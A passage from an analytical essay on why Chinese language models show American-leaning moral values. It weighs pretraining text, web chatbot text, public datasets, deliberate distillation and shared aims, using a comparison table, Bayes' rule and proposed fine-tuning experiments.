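The last possibility is that Chinese and American developers share an aim. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless, which is the standard American goal. But something must judge which replies are harmless. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a scorer for reinforcement learning, having it grade answers against lists of criteria.

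Tang and Yen's experiment showed that a scorer can pass on a disposition to a student model without writing any of its answers. So an American model could influence another model through reinforcement learning, even though the model being trained generates its own attempts. But Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek trained a model on live grades from such scattered accounts.

Each source leads to different expectations about where American values should appear. The table assumes that only one source is at work.

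| Only source | Base models | Questions in Chinese | Chinese models older than ChatGPT | Laboratories that distilled little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pretraining text | Present | Weaker, if Chinese text brings other attitudes | Present | Present |
| Chatbot text on the web | Present, stronger in newer models | Weaker, if most of that text is English | Almost absent | Present |
| Public datasets | Absent | Present, if the training carries over between languages | Absent or weak | Present |
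| Deliberate distillation | Absent | Present, if the training carries over | Absent | Weak or absent |
| Shared aim | Absent | Present, mainly on questions about harm | Absent, unless the developer already had this aim | Present |
| **Tested?** | Only for preferences between countries | Yes, by Haslett and colleagues | Not by Haslett and colleagues | Partly, through companies nobody has accused |

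Bladon and Bent found that most Chinese base models had little preference for or against China in English. That doesn't show what the models would say about divorce. Newer base models are harder to interpret because their pretraining can include assistant conversations, as Conmy suspects of Qwen3.5-9B. If such a base model gave American answers, those answers could have come from distilled text.

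**Questions in Chinese.** Haslett and colleagues found that the language of the question made little difference, which counts against the idea that a model has one set of moral attitudes for English and another for Chinese. Post-training may have given the models the same manner in both languages, and any of the last three sources in the table could have this effect. Chinese web text may also be more liberal about private life than the Chinese population is, since younger and better-educated people probably write more of it. English and Chinese text would then push a model in much the same direction.

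**Models older than ChatGPT.** Tsinghua University published the weights of GLM-130B, a model trained on both Chinese and English, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers could give it the moral foundations statements and read its ratings from its next-token probabilities:

rating = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k), for k = 1 to 5.

If the model gave "4" a probability of 0.3, "5" a probability of 0.1 and every other rating a probability of 0, its rating would be (1.2 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 4.25. If the ratings clearly followed the American pattern, they would show that a Chinese model can acquire these values without ChatGPT. An unclear pattern would be less informative, because a model that old may not understand the task.

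The moral foundations survey included Baidu's Ernie 4.5 and 01.AI's Yi-34B. Both models leaned towards American answers more than the average Chinese respondent did, though neither company appears in Anthropic's two reports or among the six companies in the American advisory. This is some evidence that a model can lean this way without large-scale distillation. But nobody has shown that the two companies didn't distil. They may have done so on a scale too small to attract attention, or used public datasets full of ChatGPT's answers.

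Chinese models also rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. A student model that copies its teacher imperfectly should usually end up between its starting point and the teacher, not beyond the teacher. The difference is small, and the average American model may not resemble the actual teacher, so this is only weak evidence that something besides copying is involved.

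On this evidence, deliberate distillation probably wasn't needed to produce the American lean that Haslett and colleagues measured. Ruling out any influence from American models' outputs is much harder, because those outputs could also have reached Chinese models through the web and public datasets.

### Why the mixture doesn't reveal the source

Political censorship in a Chinese model shows where the developer overrode the model's default behaviour, but not where that default came from. It therefore doesn't establish that the model's other values were copied from American models.

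The reinforcement learning penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour works the same way whether the model learned that behaviour from English web pages, a public dataset or Claude's outputs. A developer who trained only the model's political answers would produce the same mixture of American-style values and Chinese political censorship in all three cases.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, makes the point precisely. Let M be the mixture, D the explanation that the general values came mainly from deliberate distillation, and S the explanation that they came mainly from shared text and methods:

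P(D | M) / P(S | M) = [P(M | D) / P(M | S)] × [P(D) / P(S)].

The first fraction on the right measures how much better one explanation predicts the mixture than the other. Given China's content rules, both predict it about equally well, so the fraction is close to 1. Someone who thought distillation half as likely as the alternative before learning about the censorship should still think so afterwards. The censorship also isn't evidence against distillation, since a laboratory could have copied an American model's honest answer about Tiananmen and then trained its own model to stop giving it.

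The inference also assumes that the developer shaped only the model's political answers. But Chinese law requires companies to prevent discrimination too, so the developer could have deliberately taught the model to give American-sounding answers about sex, faith or ethnicity.

### Evidence that would single out distillation

If a model learned its values from a particular teacher model, it should share that teacher's peculiarities as well as the values common to American models. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, which allow only a rough comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the more secular or independent option much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max did. This gives no sign that either model especially resembles Claude, though they may not have been trained on outputs from this version of Claude.

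A close match between a Chinese model's answers and an American model's wouldn't prove that one learned from the other. In Negru and colleagues' data, Qwen 2.5 was closer to GPT-4.1 than Llama was, but Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 months before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so Qwen can't have learned its answers from GPT-4.1.

Alibaba's models now offer a better comparison, because Anthropic has named Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the ones it thinks used Claude's outputs. Researchers could find moral questions on which Claude differs from GPT and Gemini, then ask Qwen3 and the later models those questions. A shift towards Claude's answers in particular would be good evidence of distillation. Researchers would also need to test newer models from companies that nobody has accused, since the spread of Claude's writing on the web could cause the same shift.

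A controlled experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would take one Chinese base model, ideally with chatbot text removed from its pretraining data, and make two copies. They would fine-tune one on an American model's answers and the other on answers to the same prompts by Chinese writers who didn't use a chatbot. Let G be the amount by which a model resembles American respondents more than Chinese ones. Then

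G(with teacher) = G(base) + [G(without) − G(base)] + [G(with teacher) − G(without)].

Suppose the three values were 0.12 for the base model, 0.24 after post-training without the American teacher and 0.29 with it. Pretraining would then account for 0.12 of the final gap, ordinary post-training for another 0.12 and the American teacher for 0.05. In this invented example, the teacher has a real effect but explains only a small part of the result.

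Conmy ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction, measuring censorship with a Chinese teacher and a small American base model, so the work doesn't need a large laboratory. Using the same method with an American teacher and a Chinese base model, and measuring general values instead, would address the question directly. Some student models should learn only from answers about code and mathematics, which are mostly what Chinese laboratories wanted.

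Two sources might each be enough to produce these values. So if the copies with and without the American teacher ended up with the same values, the teacher would not be needed to produce them, but DeepSeek's models could still have learned them from an American model. Finding out whether they did would require the company's training records, including who or what wrote the ordinary questions and answers it used to fine-tune R1.
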